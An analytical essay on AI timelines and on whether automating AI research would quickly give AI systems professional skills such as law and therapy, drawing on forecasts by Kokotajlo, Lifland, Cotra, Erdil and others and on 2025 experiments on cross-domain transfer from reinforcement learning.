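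Because each step multiplies the one before, a small change in one estimate can greatly change the result. Suppose the climb from the median researcher to the best takes 25 years, the upper end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, instead of 5. The last step then takes about 18,000 human years. Dividing by 250 gives 72 years, and dividing by 2,000 gives nine. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the million years at the top of their range is probably too high. They also point out that the forecast assumes no increase in the computing power used for training, which would probably grow.

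The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how long the professional skills would take. Half a jump takes about 17 years of human-only research if it comes at the beginning of the last step and 38 if it comes at the end. With the speed-up, either takes two to three weeks. On the median inputs, AI would therefore take less than a month to gain every skill that separates an AI researcher from a lawyer, a surgeon planning an operation, a therapist and everyone else who does cognitive work.

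Most of these inputs are guesses. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Lifland told AXRP that the biggest weakness was probably the human-only years, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. Kokotajlo had supplied some of the estimates, and Lifland had roughly extrapolated from these to further milestones.

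The speed-up of 250 comes partly from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The survey asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people. The median answer was 3.25 times when counting only research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Two such improvements multiply to roughly ten, and ten times the earlier speed-up of 25 is 250. This calculation estimates the speed of research, not how fast an AI could learn to treat depression.

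### What the years measure

The 95 years are years of software research, in which a fixed number of people at one AI company improve its algorithms on a fixed supply of chips. They don't include training as a doctor or practice in court. The 250 is also a speed-up of software research, so dividing 95 years by 250 makes sense only if the last step requires only software research.

If just one of the 95 years is spent waiting to see whether patients recover or relapse, the other 94 shrink to about eight weeks, but the waiting still takes a year. The step then takes nearly fourteen months, and waiting accounts for 86% of that time.

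This kind of objection is usually called Amdahl's law, after the principle that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better judgement can compensate for a slow part. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, an AI that chooses much better experiments can still more than double the rate of progress, because it learns more from each one. They also expect synthetic (AI-generated) data to reduce the need to collect data from people.

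The reply works well for AI research, where one better experiment can replace a hundred mediocre ones. It works only partly for therapy, because a brilliant researcher might learn from fifty patients what a clumsy one learns from five thousand, but the fifty still need months to get better. AI research may have limits too. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report according to which limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after research is automated.

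### The successor model and the forecasts of 2026

The successor model from December 2025 drops the human-only years. It simulates an AI company whose computing power grows, and it treats programming and research taste separately. It also includes top-expert-dominating AI as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

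The three months make this partly a test of learning. The hypothetical system that can learn a new field in about a month could pass without being good at therapy today. It could also pass without ever becoming good at therapy if therapists fell within the remaining 5%. A trial lawyer's courtroom work isn't a remote job, so the test doesn't cover it.

The model adds little to the argument about transfer. It calculates general abilities from research ability, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this translation "very rough". One setting is how far an AI must surpass the best human researcher before it matches the experts in every other field. This adjustable setting replaces the half jump of the earlier forecast, but its value is still a judgement. A reader who had discussed the model with its developers listed it among the settings that could extend the time from automated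 coding to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.

The model also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen his timelines "a bit". That may be right for programming, but the assumption is a large one for therapy, where it implies that useful evidence about patients accumulates as fast as algorithms improve.

Its results show slower progress than the earlier forecast. With Lifland's settings, improvements in research taste alone lead to ever faster progress in only 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In his AXRP interview, Lifland's own median estimate was about 15 months from automated coding to top-expert-dominating AI and two years to superintelligence. He also gave a roughly one-in-five chance that superintelligence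 would take more than ten years.

Three months after the model came out, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. Automating coding earlier would start the whole sequence sooner, but the revised dates are not evidence that legal or therapeutic skill would come soon after research ability.

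## The view that professional skills need practice in the world

It is possible to expect AI to take over AI research soon and still doubt that a data centre full of automated researchers would turn out good lawyers or therapists. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues for this combination in five steps:

1. People and models alike have to practise most skills before they master them.
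2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have no suitable data for a model to practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency can't make up for this, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulation can't make up for it either. Automated researchers can't judge success at work they don't yet understand, and people reveal many of their preferences only when they act on them.
5. Skill in most fields outside coding therefore has to wait for deployment, the use of AI by real people and organisations.

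Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects an AI system that improves itself in isolation to earn better and better test scores without becoming much more capable outside the laboratory. He admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. His conclusion is about superintelligence, and a competent family lawyer needs far less ability than that, so a step in his argument could be true of the best possible lawyer but not of an adequate one.

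### Teaching skills one at a time

Reed's evidence that models need practice is how companies now train them. They put much of their effort into purpose-built training environments. One for accountancy might contain a working copy of a spreadsheet program, a set of messy accounts and a program that checks the finished balance sheet. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, which says each one takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. He reasons that nobody would need to work this way if skill spread easily from one task to the next.

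The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that the same practice presents a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, teaching them Excel in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. He added that a company that wanted only an automated AI researcher wouldn't have to teach its model to make a consultant's slides.

But a company that expects a breakthrough in three years still has to sell something this year, and customers will pay for help with spreadsheets. Cotra read the companies' product work roughly this way, as the minimum that keeps investors interested. It may also be more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for skills like using a web browser, but not for whole jobs, because so much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner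 at which a biologist said she spent time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

The companies' behaviour is decent evidence that skills weren't transferring well between tasks in 2025 and early 2026. It is weaker evidence about methods that automated researchers might invent. A reader of Reed's essay also objected that neural networks sometimes start to generalize abruptly after long training with little apparent progress.

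### Text about a task and records of the task

Reed asks how well models would write code today if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have been painful and taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are in that position now. The internet is full of text about them, but it consists of descriptions, commentary and advice. Code is unusual because the program a programmer writes is the work itself. He suggests that training a model for most other jobs is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

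A model that has read only text about a job, and no records of people doing it, may give excellent advice about the job without being able to do it well. For a law firm settling a commercial dispute, a negotiation handbook might advise keeping a concession back for the last round. A record of the negotiation would include the partner's emails to the client, seven drafts of the offer with everyone's changes, a note of the phone call in which the other side's lawyer hesitated, and the sum they agreed. Similarly, a therapy manual might recommend exploring a patient's mixed feelings about change. A record of the therapy would include a recording in which the patient says "fine" and the therapist waits eleven seconds before asking about the patient's sister, along with the fact that the patient came back the following week.

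Some legal work resembles coding. A contract, for example, is text, and the client pays mostly for the finished document. Reed concedes that some legal work is an exception, as coding is, because AI companies do that work themselves and can learn from their own use of their models.

The other records often exist too, even if they aren't public. Law firms keep correspondence and drafts for years. Clinics that train therapists commonly record sessions for supervisors, and services that offer therapy by text message have both sides of every conversation. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that privacy concerns have left almost no recordings or transcripts of therapy. The post gives no source, and the claim is probably truer of the records researchers can get than of those that exist. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual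 Learning* (2026), Patel expects AI companies to pursue such material, perhaps by subsidizing customers who let models train on their sessions and withholding the best models from those who refuse. Confidentiality makes this harder in law and medicine than in most businesses.

A bigger problem is that old records lack what Patel calls "grindability" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). In a coding environment, a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same problem from the same starting point, and comparing their results shows which choices worked. Nobody can rerun a court trial a thousand times, changing one question to the witness each time. The case file records what the lawyer did and how the case ended, but not whether her closing speech helped or hurt.

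*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example of how medical records can mislead. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic checked it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the fact that someone was already treating it. The tool was far simpler than a modern language model, but the problem is in the data and would mislead a more capable system too.

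Reed's claim about data is therefore partly right. Records that companies could buy would probably let a model imitate what good professionals usually do, which may be enough for much ordinary work. But to surpass the best professionals, a system needs to discover what would have worked better, and the records are a poor basis for that.

### Fast learners still need something to learn from

The argument from sample efficiency was that a quick enough learner could manage with very few examples. Reed doubts that the industry has a strong record of improving sample efficiency. He cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the gain in what models achieve per unit of computing to better data rather than better algorithms. His main objection is that a system can't learn anything from zero examples, however efficiently it learns.

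Machines have certainly needed far more practice than people. The same forum post gives the example of AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated many human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a human professional who had played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. AlphaStar is an old system, though, and Patel points out that today's models learn far more efficiently from the material in a session than they do in training.

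Human trainees are the best evidence against Reed at this point. A pupil barrister watches some trials and conducts a few small ones. A trainee therapist may see a few dozen patients under supervision. Neither has read ten million case files, so the number of cases needed can be small. But the cases are real, and the trainees already have more than twenty years of practice at noticing other people's reactions, such as annoyance.

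Cotra gave a rough picture of the middle ground. After ten million attempts at various video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. The figures were an illustration, not an estimate, but they show the limits of sample efficiency as support for the fast view, since it can cut the number of real cases a thousandfold without eliminating the need for them.

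### Simulated clients

Reed has two doubts about the artificial clients that automated researchers might write. The first is how the researchers would know that the practice was working. SWE-bench tests models on repairing faults in public software projects, and a program checks the repairs. According to Reed, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that the program accepts. If scores can be that far from the real standard in programming, where checking is easiest, scores from a simulated patient could be much further from it.

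Reed calls his other doubt more fundamental and more speculative. He traces it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets use knowledge scattered among so many people that no planner could collect it. A company can't look up whether people will buy a new product, because most of them haven't decided. On Reed's account, this information comes into being when people choose, so even a perfectly intelligent simulator couldn't produce it beforehand.

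The Hayekian argument is persuasive about launching a product, and somewhat persuasive about law, where a client may not know whether she will accept an offer until it is made. Lawyers also face opponents who adapt. Narayanan told Cotra something similar about running a company, where success means having an edge over others, so an ability that everyone can copy gives nobody an edge. A litigation strategy that wins against this year's lawyers may lose against next year's, who have the same software. Therapy patients don't compete with one another, and a depressed person who withdraws from treatment this year probably behaves much like one who did so ten years ago. The Hayekian argument is therefore much weaker for therapy, though success is still difficult to judge.

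Professional schools already use simulation. Medical students practise on actors, and law students argue invented cases in mock courts. No school treats this as a replacement for supervised work with real people, but it evidently reduces how much of that work students need.

Patel describes a further possibility, which he calls "dreaming". An AI system would spend a week at a real job, build a simulation of it, and practice in the simulation for the equivalent of months. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, did something similar with Atari games, playing through dozens of imagined steps for each real one. Patel thinks that after two hours with an unfamiliar game it would probably beat a human beginner. He considers the idea much more speculative outside games, since a frightened client is harder to simulate than an Atari screen. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his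 former student Khurram Javed have stronger doubts about simulation. In the interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, published by Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" and have founded a company to build the alternative.

Reed's objection to simulation is strong for a sealed data centre, where nothing ever corrects the artificial patients, but much weaker for a company that can correct them against real patients. Simulation would then help the company get more out of real experience, reducing the need for practice in the world without eliminating it.

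### Learning on the job

A system that learned as it worked wouldn't need to have the skills at the start. Patel thinks this is the ability current models most lack, and compares them to a line of students trying to learn the saxophone. The first student tries it, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next reads the notes and tries it for the first time. However good the notes become, no student will ever play well, because each gets only one attempt. Models that keep written notes between sessions are in a similar position.

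One possible remedy is self-distillation. Suppose a model works at a law firm for a week and can still consult everything it has seen there. By Friday it correctly predicts that the senior partner will strike out any paragraph about costs. Its developers then adjust the model's weights until it makes the same prediction without access to the week's text. This is useful in fields without verifiable rewards because no program has to score the work. But the method requires the model to have drawn the right lesson. A model that spent the week with patients might correctly conclude that they like reassurance, even though reassurance can be bad for them.

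Existing products fall well short of this. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, a programming tool that predicts which edits programmers will accept and keeps learning from use. It gets over 400 million requests a day, and all its users teach it the same thing. He knew of no system that learned different things from different users, as a junior lawyer must with different partners. In December 2025 he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, with partial versions much sooner. According to *Transformer*'s "Teaching AI to learn", Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that learning on the job is a major bottleneck, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, claimed to have some evidence pointing the other way.

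Reed considers whether automated researchers could invent an excellent learning method in private and only then release the system into the world. He replies that they couldn't tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This reply is the weakest part of his case, because an AI company has plenty of problems that are new to a given model, including unfamiliar programming languages, games and its own staff's habits. Narayanan himself suggested testing whether a model can become fluent in a language from little more than a phrasebook, which requires no clients. A method that passed many such tests might still fail with patients, but it would probably do better than today's methods.

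Even so, continual learning answers only the claim that practice must take AI decades. A system that learns on the job still needs real work to learn from.

### The speed limit and what would refute it

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued that the outside world sets a "speed limit" on AI wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is hard. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trips, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much testing could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many professions to need their own loops. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so complex work may require a separate loop in each organization.

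In their conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan what would change his mind. He said the claim was too broad for a yes-or-no forecasting question, but people could still test it. For him, the most convincing evidence would be any real-world ability developed wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as "drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client". Cotra asked whether a reliable agent would count if it was far too slow and expensive to sell. He said it would be very convincing, because he didn't expect high costs to last.

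They also disagreed about why agents were unreliable. Narayanan thought that models could do more than they did dependably, and that companies would most likely close this gap slowly, through use. Cotra suspected that models lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from little data, and might quickly become reliable once they had them. Narayanan accepted that a long delay was the most likely outcome but not logically necessary.

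By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They were discussing Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. That is impressive, but it doesn't meet Narayanan's test, because the task was unusually well documented. Small operating systems are a common student project, and the code for many of them is public.

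### Impossible without deployment, or only slower

The strong claim is that AI can't gain professional skill without being deployed, and the weak claim is that it gains the skill more slowly that way. Reed's fifth step is close to the strong claim, although he allows that a company could rebuild parts of the economy for itself, at great cost. Narayanan is closer to the weak claim, because he said only that learning will "often" have to happen in real organizations, and a speed limit concerns how fast AI gains skill.

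The strong claim probably fails for drafting contracts, where records are plentiful and much of the result is in the text itself. It is unproven for work with clients. A system might learn enough from purchased records, simulation and transfer to be good with its first patient. Its developers would have to try it with patients to confirm this, but it would already have the skill. Reed tends to conflate acquiring a skill with confirming it.

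The importance of the weak claim depends on how many real cases a system needs and how quickly its developers may add more. Suppose again that a course of therapy takes four months, the first round has 50 patients, and each successful round permits a larger one. The table uses Cotra's two figures and adds a learner that needs no more than the first 50 patients.

| Courses of therapy the system needs | Each round twice the last | Each round ten times the last |
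|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 4 months |
| 10 million | 6 years | 2 years 4 months |

The bottom row is unrealistic because the last round would involve millions of patients at once. The times in the other rows are long compared with the eight weeks in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, and very short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for AI's effects on the economy. Better transfer would move a system up the table.

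AI may need practice in the world without having to be in use everywhere first. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, takes them to mean that each round of progress must wait until the previous one is widely used, but Patel expects practice to have diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. If therapy is similar, a company might get most of the practice its AI needs from a few clinics of its own.

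## Intermediate views: research as a broad job, other professions as later targets

The arguments so far have mostly treated AI research as a speciality that a system could master while staying poor at everything else. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose essay Kokotajlo and Lifland answered in their forecast, think research takes far broader abilities. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that a system able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, and that AI will take over many of those jobs first.

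### Everything a researcher does

O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett guessed that someone could do six of them with language, logic and mathematics alone. Of the five most important tasks, only standardizing drug doses and procedures qualified. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and found that much of the work needs physical presence or complicated use of a computer. Epoch AI concludes that to do all of it, a system would have to handle images and instruments as well as text, coordinate with colleagues, act independently and keep a complicated project coherent for a long time. Such a system could presumably also run an office.

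A medical scientist is an odd proxy for an AI researcher because the job includes physical work, such as handling tissue samples, that AI researchers don't do. Without that physical work, the argument rests on agency and coherence over long tasks. It is still a decent argument because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research failed at much the same things.

But the breadth of research work doesn't extend to therapy. Erdil and Barnett counted teaching medical students, advising physicians and conferring with health departments among the tasks that need only abstract reasoning. By that standard, therapy is abstract reasoning too, because the therapist mostly talks. The breadth they describe comes from using tools and materials and carrying out long projects, and a system could do all of that and still be unable to help a patient who says "fine" when they aren't. *Remote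 Labor Index* (2025), which presents a benchmark of freelance projects, argues that AI able to do all current remote work, without merely having learned the test, would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills and could take on new jobs as they appeared. But the benchmark has a similar gap, because it leaves out projects that require dealing with the client.

Erdil and Barnett also expect automating ordinary work to pay better than automating research. They estimate that research and development, public and private, produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company may not care much about this year's revenue if it believes its automated researchers will leave every competitor behind, but Epoch AI argues that they probably wouldn't speed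 up progress that much. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a company with a fixed supply of chips might soon have too few to run them. Epoch AI admits that nobody has a good estimate of how tight this limit is.

### What three forecasters made of transfer

Erdil had already argued about this with Cotra and Kokotajlo in 2023 in *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue that Habryka hosted and summarized. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

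There were other reasons for the spread besides transfer. Erdil gave even odds that the usual way of forecasting AI, from the growth of computing power, captured most of what mattered. He said he would have roughly agreed with Cotra if he had fully accepted it. But all three kept returning to transfer. Cotra's standard was the human brain, which evolved for hunting antelope but can also run companies and build rockets. She thought language models had nothing like that ability, and neither she nor Erdil expected a big improvement within a few years.

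The dialogue produced a concrete test. Suppose developers train a system on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, rewarding it for its score in games it has never seen. They then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game absent from its training, and it becomes decent after about an hour of play. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably move substantially towards the others' view. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates. Kokotajlo didn't think his forecast depended on skills transferring this well.

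Another exercise made each person's view of research clearer. Kokotajlo described a scenario in stages, and all three estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would be if events reached each stage.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| AI agents keep learning from millions of customers, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
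| AI does basically all the research inside its own company while people watch and make suggestions | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The estimate from Erdil, the most sceptical of the three, rises by 65 percentage points between the last two rows. He had read the last stage as AI doing nearly all the work of running an AI company, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. Cotra objected that the scenario had AI doing only the research, under human managers, and that such a system might not be able to do everything else. Erdil replied that he didn't expect such a system to exist, and that if it did, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all.

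If AI automated the whole job, Erdil would take that as near-proof of general ability, but he would conclude very little if it automated only research.

### A specialist in research

Cotra thought the system that Erdil didn't expect was the most likely one. Developers would train it directly on AI research until it was superb at the work, but it would remain worse than people at learning unfamiliar things. She compared it to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. In the 2023 dialogue, she guessed that a prehistoric child brought to the present would learn to code much faster than this system would learn to hunt if it had a body. She expected the weakness to leave "a bunch of awkward gaps" that would slow the work down. But she also thought that a system able to adapt to a change as large as going from the savannah to the boardroom would come only a few years after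 the first one that somebody could reasonably call AGI.

Cotra still held much the same view in a later interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She said that the further a task is from machine-learning research and software engineering, the more AI's performance will probably suffer. Current models helped her friends who did such research all day far more than they helped her, because she spent her time on grant decisions, emails and "weird thinking". She expected AI's weak spots to include negotiation, moral philosophy and policy design. She didn't list law or therapy, but much of the work in both is closer to negotiation than to debugging.

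A 2026 forecast suggests how lopsided such a system could be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of that year AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take a person years or even decades. The tasks had to be easy to check and require few new ideas, conditions that a fraud trial doesn't meet.

In Cotra's account, the other skills needn't wait for decades of practice. Automated researchers are by definition good at improving AI, so people could direct them to fill in the missing skills. A company that wanted an AI negotiator, for example, might have its research AI build one, much as it would assign a team of engineers today. This is close to the fast view, except that somebody has to decide to add those skills.

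She also described an unlucky case in which the automated researchers are good at almost nothing except making their successors learn more efficiently. After six months or a year of this, they might find a method that produces a highly general system. Someone waiting for a competent AI lawyer would see little change for most of that time.

### How their dates have moved

In comments on the dialogue in early 2025, Kokotajlo still gave 2027 as his median for AGI. Cotra had moved her dates substantially earlier because AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She was still getting almost no use out of them herself. She had expected a product that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before agents could handle an hour or more of programming, but the programming came first. This is a small piece of evidence for her view of AI as a specialist.

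Erdil shortened his forecast from 40 years to 30. AI had reached some milestones much earlier than he expected. He had suggested that it might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. But he said that long-term coherence, agency and executive function, which he treats in his essay as the test of whether AI can do a whole job, were improving roughly on trend.

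Kokotajlo's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his and Lifland's medians for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved them slightly earlier again. The August forecasts assume that only technical limits slow AI down. They also allow for the time needed to retrain a model before it benefits from a new discovery, which makes a jump from automated coding to everything else within weeks less likely. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expected top-expert-dominating AI probably in the early 2030s. That is a higher bar than doing 99% of remote jobs, so the date isn't directly comparable with her 13-year figure.

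According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), every tracked forecaster who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Many of these forecasters read and defer to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A 10% chance and a 5% chance

On January 14, 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year, giving a 10% chance to the near-full automation of AI research and 5% to top-expert-dominating AI. Near-full automation would require that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and still make progress on relevant benchmarks at more than three-quarters of its previous speed. Top-expert-dominating AI would have to beat the experts without taking much more time or money than they do.

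Her 5% for the broad system rested mainly on a scenario that began with the automation of research, to which she gave 10%. In that scenario, AI would take over research around the middle of 2026, progress would accelerate sharply, and the broad system would arrive by December. If the whole 5% came from this scenario, she was giving a 50% chance that a company that automated its research during 2026 would have the broad system by the end of the year.

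This implies a delay of roughly six months, if the automation of research was equally likely to come at any time in the year and the broad system always followed after the same interval. The broad system would then arrive before the deadline in half of the cases. The delay would have to be shorter if the automation was more likely to come late in the year, which seems natural.

A six-month delay is surprisingly short for someone who expects research AI to transfer poorly, but it makes sense if the automated researchers quickly do the remaining work themselves. The estimate also applies only to worlds in which AI took over research as early as 2026, where progress would have been extraordinarily fast. The delay could be much longer if automation comes in the 2030s. The percentages are also small, round guesses, and using 3% instead of 5% raises the result to more than eight months.

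Another forecaster, commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave early 2031 as a median for the full automation of AI research, then moved to slightly later dates after more thought. The revised dates were close to Lifland's, but put automated coding earlier and top-expert-dominating AI later, leaving a wider gap between them.

Within two months of making her forecasts, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her predictions for software had been far too conservative, but she kept her 10% forecast. She wrote that AI research also takes judgement and creativity, and that AI still seemed worse at these than human researchers. The published evidence does not show that either milestone had been reached by November.

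### Professions that have to wait their turn

Daniel Paleka attributes the lag in other professions mainly to companies' priorities. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Until that effort stops paying off, companies have little reason other than earning or raising money to automate anything else. Progress in automating research should therefore be fairly steady, because people are always working on it and have already made the easy gains. A teacher or a novelist would notice little for years, then see a more abrupt change when companies finished with research and turned to other work.

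Paleka doesn't expect this to happen through transfer. He says that models improved at everything at once between about 2019 and 2023 because they learned from the whole internet, and that developers have since gone back to deliberately teaching them particular skills. He thinks reinforcement learning will at some point generalize somewhat further, but that the remaining skills are too specialized and unrelated for models to improve at all of them at once.

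If he is right, a bad AI therapist in 2026 is mostly evidence that few talented people have tried to build a good one, and tells us little about how hard the job is. His view is a useful warning against reading too much into current failures, but it is hard to test until the companies change their priorities.

The predicted abruptness is doubtful. Paleka expects a year or two in which people use public models well below their ability in fields far from research. If the models already have that ability and it only has to be elicited, then general training must have taught it, which is still a kind of transfer. If they don't have it, someone has to build the training for each profession. Automated engineers might do this for bookkeeping in a week, but an AI company can't shorten a four-month course of therapy by giving it more attention.

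### Which jobs go first

The three views predict different sequences.

| View | While people still do part of AI research | Once AI can do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | AI gradually takes over a large share of ordinary jobs, with obvious disruption | It can already do most other jobs, and science speeds up |
| Cotra | AI becomes excellent at research and lags at work that doesn't resemble it | Automated researchers can supply the missing skills, perhaps within months |
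| Paleka | AI improves steadily at research, while other fields get less attention | Companies turn to the other professions, where change is abrupt |

By late 2026, the evidence on research favoured Cotra and Paleka. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes the leading companies as close to handing over all execution of their research to AI. It reports that in November OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also says it is quite possible that AI research will be automated before most other work, for much the same reasons as Kokotajlo and Lifland. Erdil and Barnett could answer that execution is only part of the job and that people still choose the questions.

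Evidence from other occupations fits Erdil and Barnett's view better than Paleka's. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI's performance on tasks from the labour market. It found rapid improvement across a wide range of tasks and occupations. If Paleka were right, the professions he considers neglected should have improved less. But the study covers text-based tasks, and it notes that many jobs combine these with interpersonal work that language models are less able to automate. For example, improvement in the letters AI drafts for a solicitor wouldn't show whether it could handle a meeting in which a client finally admits that one of the dates is wrong.

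## Does training in one field improve AI models in others?

If research skill carried over to other professions by itself, a superhuman AI researcher would already have some of the skills of a lawyer or therapist. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many of its skills to transfer, while Cotra and Paleka expect much less transfer. The experiments that come closest to testing this train a model on mathematics or code and compare its scores in other fields before and after. Nearly all of them use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most of these are far smaller than the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

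### Three experiments from 2025

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. This 14-billion-parameter model had been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and two others to imitate a larger model's written solutions.

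Reinforcement learning raised one copy of the model from 13% to 55.7% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition exam. That copy also improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. Its programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its score on HeadQA, a set of exam questions for health workers, rose from 37.6% to 40.2%. The better of the two copies trained by imitation reached 52% on AIME, but its programming and medical scores fell below their starting levels, and its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less than imitation did, which may be why it did less damage.

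They also calculated a transferability index, which is a model's average proportional gain in other fields divided by its average proportional gain in mathematics. On four tests that need little reasoning, the reinforcement-learning copy's index was 29%. Most of that comes from one test, CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage. The copy's CoQA score rose from 10% to 28.2%, a proportional gain of 182%, while its proportional gains on the other three tests were between 1% and 14%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5%. A model of this size that gets only a tenth of such questions right may well understand the passage but give its answers in the wrong form.

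Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also varied the training field. They collected problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do). They then trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. The models generally improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on another field, but they improved much at logic, simulation or tables only when trained on that field.

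Their explanation is that the models had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning would help them use it, whereas in the other fields they had to learn something new. One example is the zebra puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 0.6 and 1.0 out of 100 on these puzzles. A model trained on all six fields, with zebra puzzles among the logic problems, scored 39.4. A person who excelled at competition mathematics would almost certainly be able to solve some zebra puzzles without special training.

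When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained mainly on harder mathematics problems instead of a full range, it scored higher on AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on a test of short programs (73.1% versus 82.3%).

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on law, which neither study above covered, as well as on medicine and finance. They first compared 18 open-weight models with the earlier versions their developers had trained them from. On average, the models had gained 2.9 percentage points in the fields they trained in and lost 3.2 elsewhere, but results varied widely. One programming model lost 23 points outside its field, while a larger model from the same family gained 24.

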